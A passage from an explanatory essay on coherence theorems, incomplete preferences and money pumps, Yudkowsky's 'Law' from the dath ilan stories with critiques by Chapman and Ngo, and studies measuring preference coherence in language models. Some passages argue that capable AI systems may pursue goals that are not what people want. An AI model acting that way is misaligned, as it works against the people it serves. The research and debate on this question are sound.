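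Not all of these theorems rule out dominated choices. Leonard Savage's theorem, a frequent example in this debate, derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. But according to *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a recent post based on joint work with Jingni Yang, an agent who obeys Savage's axioms can be indifferent between an option and another that dominates it. Suppose the states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If every set of states counts as an event, as Savage wanted, his axioms give each state a probability of zero, although together they have a probability of 1.

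An option worth 1/n in state n is better in every state than an option worth nothing. But the first hundred states add nothing to its expected utility, and the rest add at most 1/101. Setting aside more states brings that limit as close to zero as we like, so its expected utility must be zero, and the two options tie. Mathematicians can avoid this by counting only some sets of states as events and requiring probabilities to add up across infinitely many non-overlapping events. That is probably good enough in practice, but it gives up some of Savage's generality.

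### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, objects that no theorem proves the claim Yudkowsky and others need, which is that anyone who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch books restrict beliefs, not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

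Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

Such people are vulnerable to a money pump. Someone with an egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar. They don't have to make both swaps, though. Thornley suggests a rule to never choose an option worse than one you previously turned down. Under this rule, someone who has given up the egg and dollar for the album keeps the album.

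The rule doesn't make people act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive and they know which trades are coming. It could do so only by ruling out one option as worse than something they had refused and leaving them with an option that was even worse. By transitivity, every option at the later stage would then be worse than what they had refused, and someone who looked ahead would not have refused it.

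In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs a money pump that forces someone with incomplete preferences to lose. But Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options that are no longer reachable. This is essentially the assumption behind Hammond's argument for independence. Anyone who thinks plans or past options can affect whether a choice is rational can resist both arguments. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

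### The missed cherry

Thornley's rule prevents losses, but it doesn't by itself get the 11-and-14 trader the free cherry. A trader who refuses the first offer hasn't previously turned anything down, so the rule doesn't forbid the refusal. The trader misses the cherry by accepting only trades that are strictly better. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed that agents with incomplete preferences trade this way, and Thornley points out that it makes them miss gains of this kind.

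Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers a rule that fixes the problem. Roughly, an agent compares whole plans and never picks one when it strictly prefers another available plan. If the trader knows that both offers are coming, the possible results are a banana, 13 cherries, or a banana and a cherry. The rule excludes keeping just the banana but allows either of the others, and the trader still has no single exchange rate between bananas and cherries. Incomplete preferences alone therefore don't explain the missed cherry, which comes from the trader's habit of refusing offers.

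A single price still helps a trader who doesn't know what offers are coming. Someone who values a banana at 12.5 cherries sells at 13 and later buys at 12, gaining a cherry. A trader with a gap in their preferences may keep the banana because they don't expect the second offer. Thornley would blame their ignorance rather than their preferences. That is fair, but real traders are often ignorant of future offers. This is a practical reason to have complete preferences, but it doesn't prove that everyone must.

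Petersen's formal results cover both of Keltham's concerns. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit it to. Petersen proves that agents following the rule can be both, including under uncertainty. Their preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which at least one preference is strict.

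Such an agent might gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent knows what choices lie ahead, because several plans were permissible at the start even though it followed only one. If a mule that can't compare hay with water arbitrarily heads for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay all along. When unforeseen options appear, some gaps in the agent's preferences can close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. A critical commenter replies that choosing a plan merely moves the problem to the beginning, since the agent behaves from then on as though its preferences were complete. This reply is convincing as a prediction of behaviour after the choice, but it doesn't show that the agent lost anything by having incomplete preferences.

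### Replies to Thornley

Some of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. One commenter on Thornley's post uses the term loosely, for any result showing that an agent who follows certain principles must have a certain property. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, also includes both results about dominated strategies and results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. Under a definition this broad, coherence theorems plainly exist. Thornley agrees but replies that the argument from avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility still lacks a premise.

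Wentworth thinks critics pay too much attention to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem takes probabilities as given. He points to the complete class theorem, which derives them. Suppose an agent chooses a policy for responding to observations. If no other policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some, the agent acts as though it were maximizing expected utility for some set of probabilities. This theorem is much closer to what Yudkowsky needs, but Thornley's objection applies, because the theorem assumes that the agent can already rank the results in each circumstance. Wentworth believes that the real coherence theorem hasn't been found yet. He notes that even an idealized financial market, which wastes nothing, doesn't generally behave like a single expected-utility maximizer.

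In 2024 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. An agent moves through states without any chance involved, and only the final state has value. The theorem shows that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. For example, suppose the agent can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. This is optimal from every starting state only if no state is better than another. The proof involves no bookmakers or adversaries, which answers the objection that nobody in real life uses money pumps to exploit people.

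But the theorem treats options that a person hasn't ranked as equal in value. Suppose someone choosing between the egg and the album sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and does the same when a dollar is added to the egg. The theorem implies that the egg, the album, and the egg with the dollar all have equal value, so the dollar is worth nothing. Yet if the person never has to choose between the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, they never turn down a free dollar.

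They may face a problem if a coin decides which choice they get. Suppose heads offers the egg or the album, and tails offers the egg with a dollar or the album. The first plan is to take the egg on heads and the album on tails. The second is to take the album on heads and the egg with the dollar on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, they have no preference between the two plans' outcomes. But the second plan has the same 50% chance of the album, and a 50% chance of the egg with a dollar instead of the egg alone.

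Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring the option with the better chances in cases with this structure. If they are right, people with incomplete preferences have to plan more carefully than Thornley's rule requires, but can still do so without deciding whether they prefer the egg or the album.

### Whether every behaviour is coherent

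Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, raises another problem, which is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its behaviour maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching exactly as it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump if they wanted a holiday. Shah concludes that merely maximizing some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a LessWrong reply, accepts this as technically sound.

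Coherence still has content despite this point, but one must say what the preferences are about. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has content because only final states have value. If it also allowed rewards along the way, every policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards. Keltham makes a similar assumption when he says that people want more fruit and don't care about the trading itself. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) takes the same approach to measuring coherence in language models. It proposes penalties that are zero whenever some objective could explain a model's stated beliefs or choices, and notes that this doesn't restrict what the objective is.

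Grace replies to Shah that coherence depends on what an agent wants, not just on what an observer could suppose it wants. In one of Grace's examples, a bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. Some strange utility function fits these purchases, but if the bot wants to save the user money, it has a reason to change. Grace adds that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely even if it rules none out.

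Grace expects such changes to be modest. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to start wanting to ride dolphins. Similarly, the 11-and-14 trader could stop missing cherries by settling on a price. But the trader could plan ahead instead, so pressure to avoid waste need not produce complete preferences. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

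## How readers use the idea, and the objections to each use

Readers use Law to understand Yudkowsky, to improve their own thinking, and to predict what powerful minds will be like. The gaps in the coherence theorems matter a lot for predicting how a machine will behave, but hardly at all for understanding how Yudkowsky thinks.

### A key to Yudkowsky's worldview

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, did not take to many of the claims in the dath ilan stories. His main conclusion from them was that Yudkowsky deeply believes the world is Lawful, so that real intelligence, coordination and ethics are very imperfect approximations of ideals that mathematics can define. In a passage Ngo quotes, a character with two years' exposure to Earth judges the planet by its distance from ideal coordination and calls it "one gigantic failure fractal". The character says that individuals form groups that don't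 express their preferences, and the groups form governments that offend all their members.

Ngo warns that fiction is a fairly unreliable guide to what its author believes. On Law, Yudkowsky's non-fiction mostly matches the story, since his 2018 essay on law-thinking treats Bayes' theorem in much the same way. The idea of Law fits ethics less well. Keltham tells Pilar that her "utilityfunction is not up for grabs", meaning that the facts can't change what she wants, and Yudkowsky doubts that any deeper law lies beneath Fun Theory.

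The LessWrong reviewer of *planecrash* says one form of argument recurs throughout Yudkowsky's philosophy. Keltham starts with a few common-sense conditions, derives the only solution that meets them, and concludes that anyone who does otherwise will sometimes do something obviously dumb. The reviewer had not noticed from Yudkowsky's earlier essays how central this argument was. The description is good, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. Someone who splits a group's earnings evenly breaks one of Shapley's conditions without doing anything obviously dumb.

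The reviewer admires the system and thinks much of its mathematics is correct. But they don't think it is rigorous enough for its predictions, including those about AI risk, to resemble the predictions of a tested scientific theory. They consider it closer to a worldview or a philosophy. In a later review of their own post, they compare it to a macroeconomic theory, which sometimes gives coherent predictions but doesn't let anyone "turn a crank" and calculate what happens next. They also suspect it is too neat.

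This verdict counts against treating Yudkowsky's forecasts as consequences of theorems. Readers can still use Law to interpret him, because even a mistaken worldview can explain what its author thinks.

### A standard for one's own thinking

Keltham also teaches habits of mind. One lesson in *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented* starts with a fable about a child who insists that an invisible creature lives in the closet but won't bet on anything that should happen if it does. Keltham wants his students to feel the difference between expecting something and thinking they ought to believe it, usually because of a verbal argument. He also wants them to notice when they are drawn to a belief only because their friends hold it, and to switch off that pressure without jumping to the opposite belief.

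Pilar asks whether she should work out what she wants to be true and then not believe it. Keltham says no, since wanting the sun to shine doesn't make it dark outside. Somebody who guessed every coin flip wrong would need excellent information about the coins. A wish isn't evidence in either direction, so she should catch the "flinch" towards or away from a thought and keep it from influencing what she believes.

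His principle of the bottom line extends the point about lost 2s to any conclusion that people write down first and argue for afterwards. Such a conclusion is only as reliable as the process that picked it. This follows quite directly from Bayes' rule. If someone would have produced the same argument whether or not the conclusion was true, hearing it should not change the odds that the conclusion is true. Knowing more about fallacies can even make such a person worse at thinking, because they will use the knowledge mainly against arguments they dislike. The advice about flinches is a psychological claim about what helps people follow the rule, and it has no similar derivation.

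Dath ilani learn Law as children, and Keltham worries that learning it as an adult could make someone "fracture". He thinks people who grow up without the training may develop what he calls an Edifice, a belief they can no longer question because they have defended it so often and flinched from every counterargument. Removing an Edifice could do the person a lot of damage.

Pilar volunteers to find out. She wants to become a Keeper, a member of the order that takes this training furthest. Ordinary dath ilani say that whatever the truth can destroy should be destroyed "eventually", while Keepers say "immediately". Keltham doesn't recommend the Keepers' way to most people. He thinks they should let a little bravery and poetry into their decisions, even if that makes the decisions very slightly less accurate.

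Keltham spends a few hours going through as much of his childhood training as he can remember, and Pilar keeps telling him that she is fine. The next day she says that she is fighting a battle that she wins by destroying her hope of seeing her family again, so that she can stop thinking about it. Keltham answers that the chance of seeing them is a question of fact. If it is below 1%, she should believe that it is, and if she wants to stop thinking about it, she should learn to control her attention rather than distort the estimate. He admits that he should have taught her earlier to settle questions of fact separately from questions about what to want or do.

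Some readers have tried to make the lessons easier to use. One paid another to compile *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, which gives links and podcast timings so that people can find a lecture without searching the whole story. Max H, a LessWrong writer, has suggested a textbook of Law, or a new curriculum like the one at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Another reader thinks the lessons only work as part of the story, because people have to watch characters they care about try them and sometimes fail.

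There doesn't seem to be good evidence that the lessons work. The person who posted the excerpts about Pilar asked readers to report anything useful they found in them. One reply mentions a desire for closure, a desire to appear smart, and a tendency to overreact to a new argument for a minute or so. These are sensible observations, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. A real test would compare the forecasts or decisions of people who had the training with those of similar people who hadn't.

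It is also unclear how much of any benefit would come from the mathematics. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2018 essay, CFAR dropped its class on Bayes' rule against his wishes and taught a technique for resolving disagreements that often involves no probabilities. A commenter on one of Ngo's posts recalls the conclusion of a discussion with David Chapman, that LessWrong's practical insights are excellent but people don't need the Bayesian framework to understand them.

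### Choosing the problem

Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, thinks the framework solves the easy part of reasoning. Before anyone can use Bayes' rule, they must decide what the hypotheses are and what counts as evidence. Someone investigating manic depression could treat each grain of sand in the universe as a possible sole cause, but nobody does, because background understanding rules out sand before any calculation starts. The investigator also needs the right vocabulary. "Sadness" may lump together several different things, while a list of every neuron's voltage would make far too many distinctions. Chapman thinks a formulation can be useful or useless but not true or false, and that finding a good one often takes most of the effort.

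Chapman's master's thesis was about planning. For example, a robot that can move one block at a time has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it puts red on green first, it gets stuck. Earlier planning programs were complicated and didn't always work. Chapman recast the problem without probabilities, using a logic of what must be true, or could be true, given only a partial order of actions. He proved that the resulting program always finds a plan if one exists.

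This is a good objection to the view that rationality is just Bayes' rule. It is weaker against Law in Keltham's sense, which includes logic. Chapman's solution is a nice example of Validity.

Chapman's later work with Phil Agre is harder to reconcile with Law. Chapman had proved that the general planning problem has no efficient solution, yet people get things done all day. After watching them, the two concluded that people rarely plan everything in advance. Someone scrambling eggs looks in the pan to see what to do next. Chapman and Agre wrote programs that handled uncertain surroundings by checking them, without representing uncertainty.

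A law-thinker can reply that such programs work because they approximate the choices an ideal reasoner would make, and can measure how far they fall short. That is fair, but to measure this, someone must first choose a list of possible situations and a way of scoring results, and the theorems don't help much with those choices.

Some commenters on the 2018 essay complain that Yudkowsky misdescribes people who reject law-thinking. He portrays them as mistaking an ideal for a recipe, but one commenter says that their real objection is to treating a model as though it were the world, which leads law-thinkers to underestimate how far the two differ. Another cites the physicist Richard Feynman's story about rats in a corridor with a row of doors. An experimenter named Young wanted the rats to go to the third door from wherever they started, but they kept returning to the door where the food had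 been before, even after he repainted the doors and disguised the smells. They were going by the sound of the floor, and he only fixed this by setting the corridor in sand. Someone who had modelled the corridor as pure geometry would have left out the sound.

Yudkowsky can accept all this and still say the corridor has a shortest path. But the complaint is reasonable as a point about priorities, because the hard part of the rat experiment was discovering that the model needed to include sound.

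Ngo raises a related objection in *Against strong bayesianism*, which opposes using Bayesian reasoning as the ideal for thinking about less capable agents. The 2024 essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* develops the objection, arguing that people should reason mainly with models, which can be partly true, instead of propositions that are simply true or false. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the centre, which seems ridiculous because there are mountains. Ngo would keep the sphere as a model, in which those distances are exactly equal, and ask separately how well the model fits the Earth.

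Ngo also thinks it makes little sense to measure progress in physics by the evidence each person contributes. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. If every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about how to unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, physicists would have done so long ago. Most of the work is in constructing theories, and Bayesian reasoning helps mainly once there are theories to compare. Ngo therefore regards Bayesian reasoning as a special case suited to simple situations, such as bets, where one of the available hypotheses is exactly true.

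John Wentworth replies that partial truth is the wrong remedy. If someone says a shop is "500 metres away", the useful question is how many metres off the figure might be, not how true the sentence is. Bayesian reasoning can also use a large model in which a sentence's meaning depends on context and the speaker's intent. Ngo answers that vagueness isn't uncertainty. Someone who assigns a probability of 80 or 90% to the Earth being a sphere, and accepts the definition of a sphere, has to assign the same probability to the absurd claim that every point on the Earth's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre.

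Wentworth has the stronger argument, because "sphere" means something looser in the first sentence than in the definition. A Bayesian who keeps the two meanings apart avoids the absurd conclusion. Ngo has since said that opening the essay with partial truth was a mistake and that the main point was about models. The two are close on that point, since Wentworth agrees that large models matter more than isolated propositions, and that Bayesianism by itself offers "little-to-nothing" about how to solve these problems.

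### A claim about powerful minds

In a 2023 LessWrong dialogue about AI risk, Max H argues that systems are capable "precisely to the degree" that they embody Validity, Probability, Utility and Decision, whether or not anyone would call them agents. If he is right, making AI more capable also makes it more Lawful, even if nobody is trying to do that.

A commenter asked Max H to say exactly which properties he means, and to prove in some simple setting that capability requires them or that they make an agent dangerous. Max H answered that he was claiming, not showing, that ideal agents are maximally Lawful. He also allowed that less Lawful agents won't do worse in every situation, and that some powerful minds might not be Lawful. These concessions are sensible, but they largely undercut his use of the word "precisely".

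He then tried to shift the burden of proof. He argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can easily construct a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, and that it will often be simpler. Another commenter cited Petersen's rule, which protects agents with incomplete preferences. Max H replied that an agent with complete preferences wouldn't need the rule. He added that if an agent loses nothing by following the rule, a powerful agent that follows it will still tend to get what it wants, which may not be what people want.

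Max H's last point is good, because an agent doesn't need complete preferences to be dangerous. But it makes his main claim less important, since the danger then doesn't depend on full Lawfulness. Also, someone could build a simpler agent, but training might not produce one. That depends on how training works, so researchers' measurements are relevant.

### Coherence in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and counted preference cycles, like the one with the pizza toppings. Larger models had fewer cycles, and the largest had them in less than 1% of sampled triples. The values larger models placed on gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility.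 In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results support Max H, except on completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that they had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model can answer a forced question decisively and still have the kind of gap Thornley describes. Detecting such a gap requires a test like adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg.

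In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers on choices such as which of two questions to answer, and again found fewer cycles in more capable models. Several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option presented, so the researchers corrected for this when they estimated how strong the preferences were.

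Language models do less well on stricter tests of consistency. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus random noise of the usual kind, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Picking A over C only 60% of the time would break this rule without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations in every model and dataset tested, which no single ranking with such noise can explain. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports very few cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1, but the models' choices between two options could depend on what else was available.

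Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the finding that coherence grows with scale in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, every one with more of what made the outcome worth choosing than the last. They compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model has a preference for an outcome, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The figures below are the percentages of these seven-version series in which a model always did so.

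| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model does best in both columns, and models of every size do better when given time to reason. The test is strict, because one small dip makes a whole series fail. Even so, the full-sized model doesn't beat Mini, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent.

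Researchers have also built a Dutch book against a language model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock's price for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. A bettor could exploit inconsistencies between its answers for an average guaranteed profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.1 cents in 48 cases and at least one cent in six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents, so the model clearly violates the laws of probability, though usually not by much.

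Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single ranking for each of seven models predicted about 94% of the choices not used to build the ranking, but it also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Wang and colleagues mention a separate attempt to use models' preferences to get better work out of them, which had no reliable effect. This matters more for Max H's argument than a few cyclic preferences do, because Utility is supposed to describe what guides an agent's actions.

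Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a bias, while one that gives different answers each time has variance. They divided error into

error = bias² + variance,

and defined incoherence as variance divided by error. They usually asked each question at least 30 times, using science and general-knowledge tests, programming tasks and safety questions. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

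The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also more incoherent, with similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Larger models improved mainly by reducing bias, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

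Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure, incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If a model's error falls from 0.40, half of it variance, to 0.10, four-fifths of it variance, its incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The main tests also had correct answers fixed in advance, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives fitted those tasks well. They say bias could dominate instead where the objective is poorly specified. Averaging several answers reduced variance, but a machine acting in the world often can't go back and try again.
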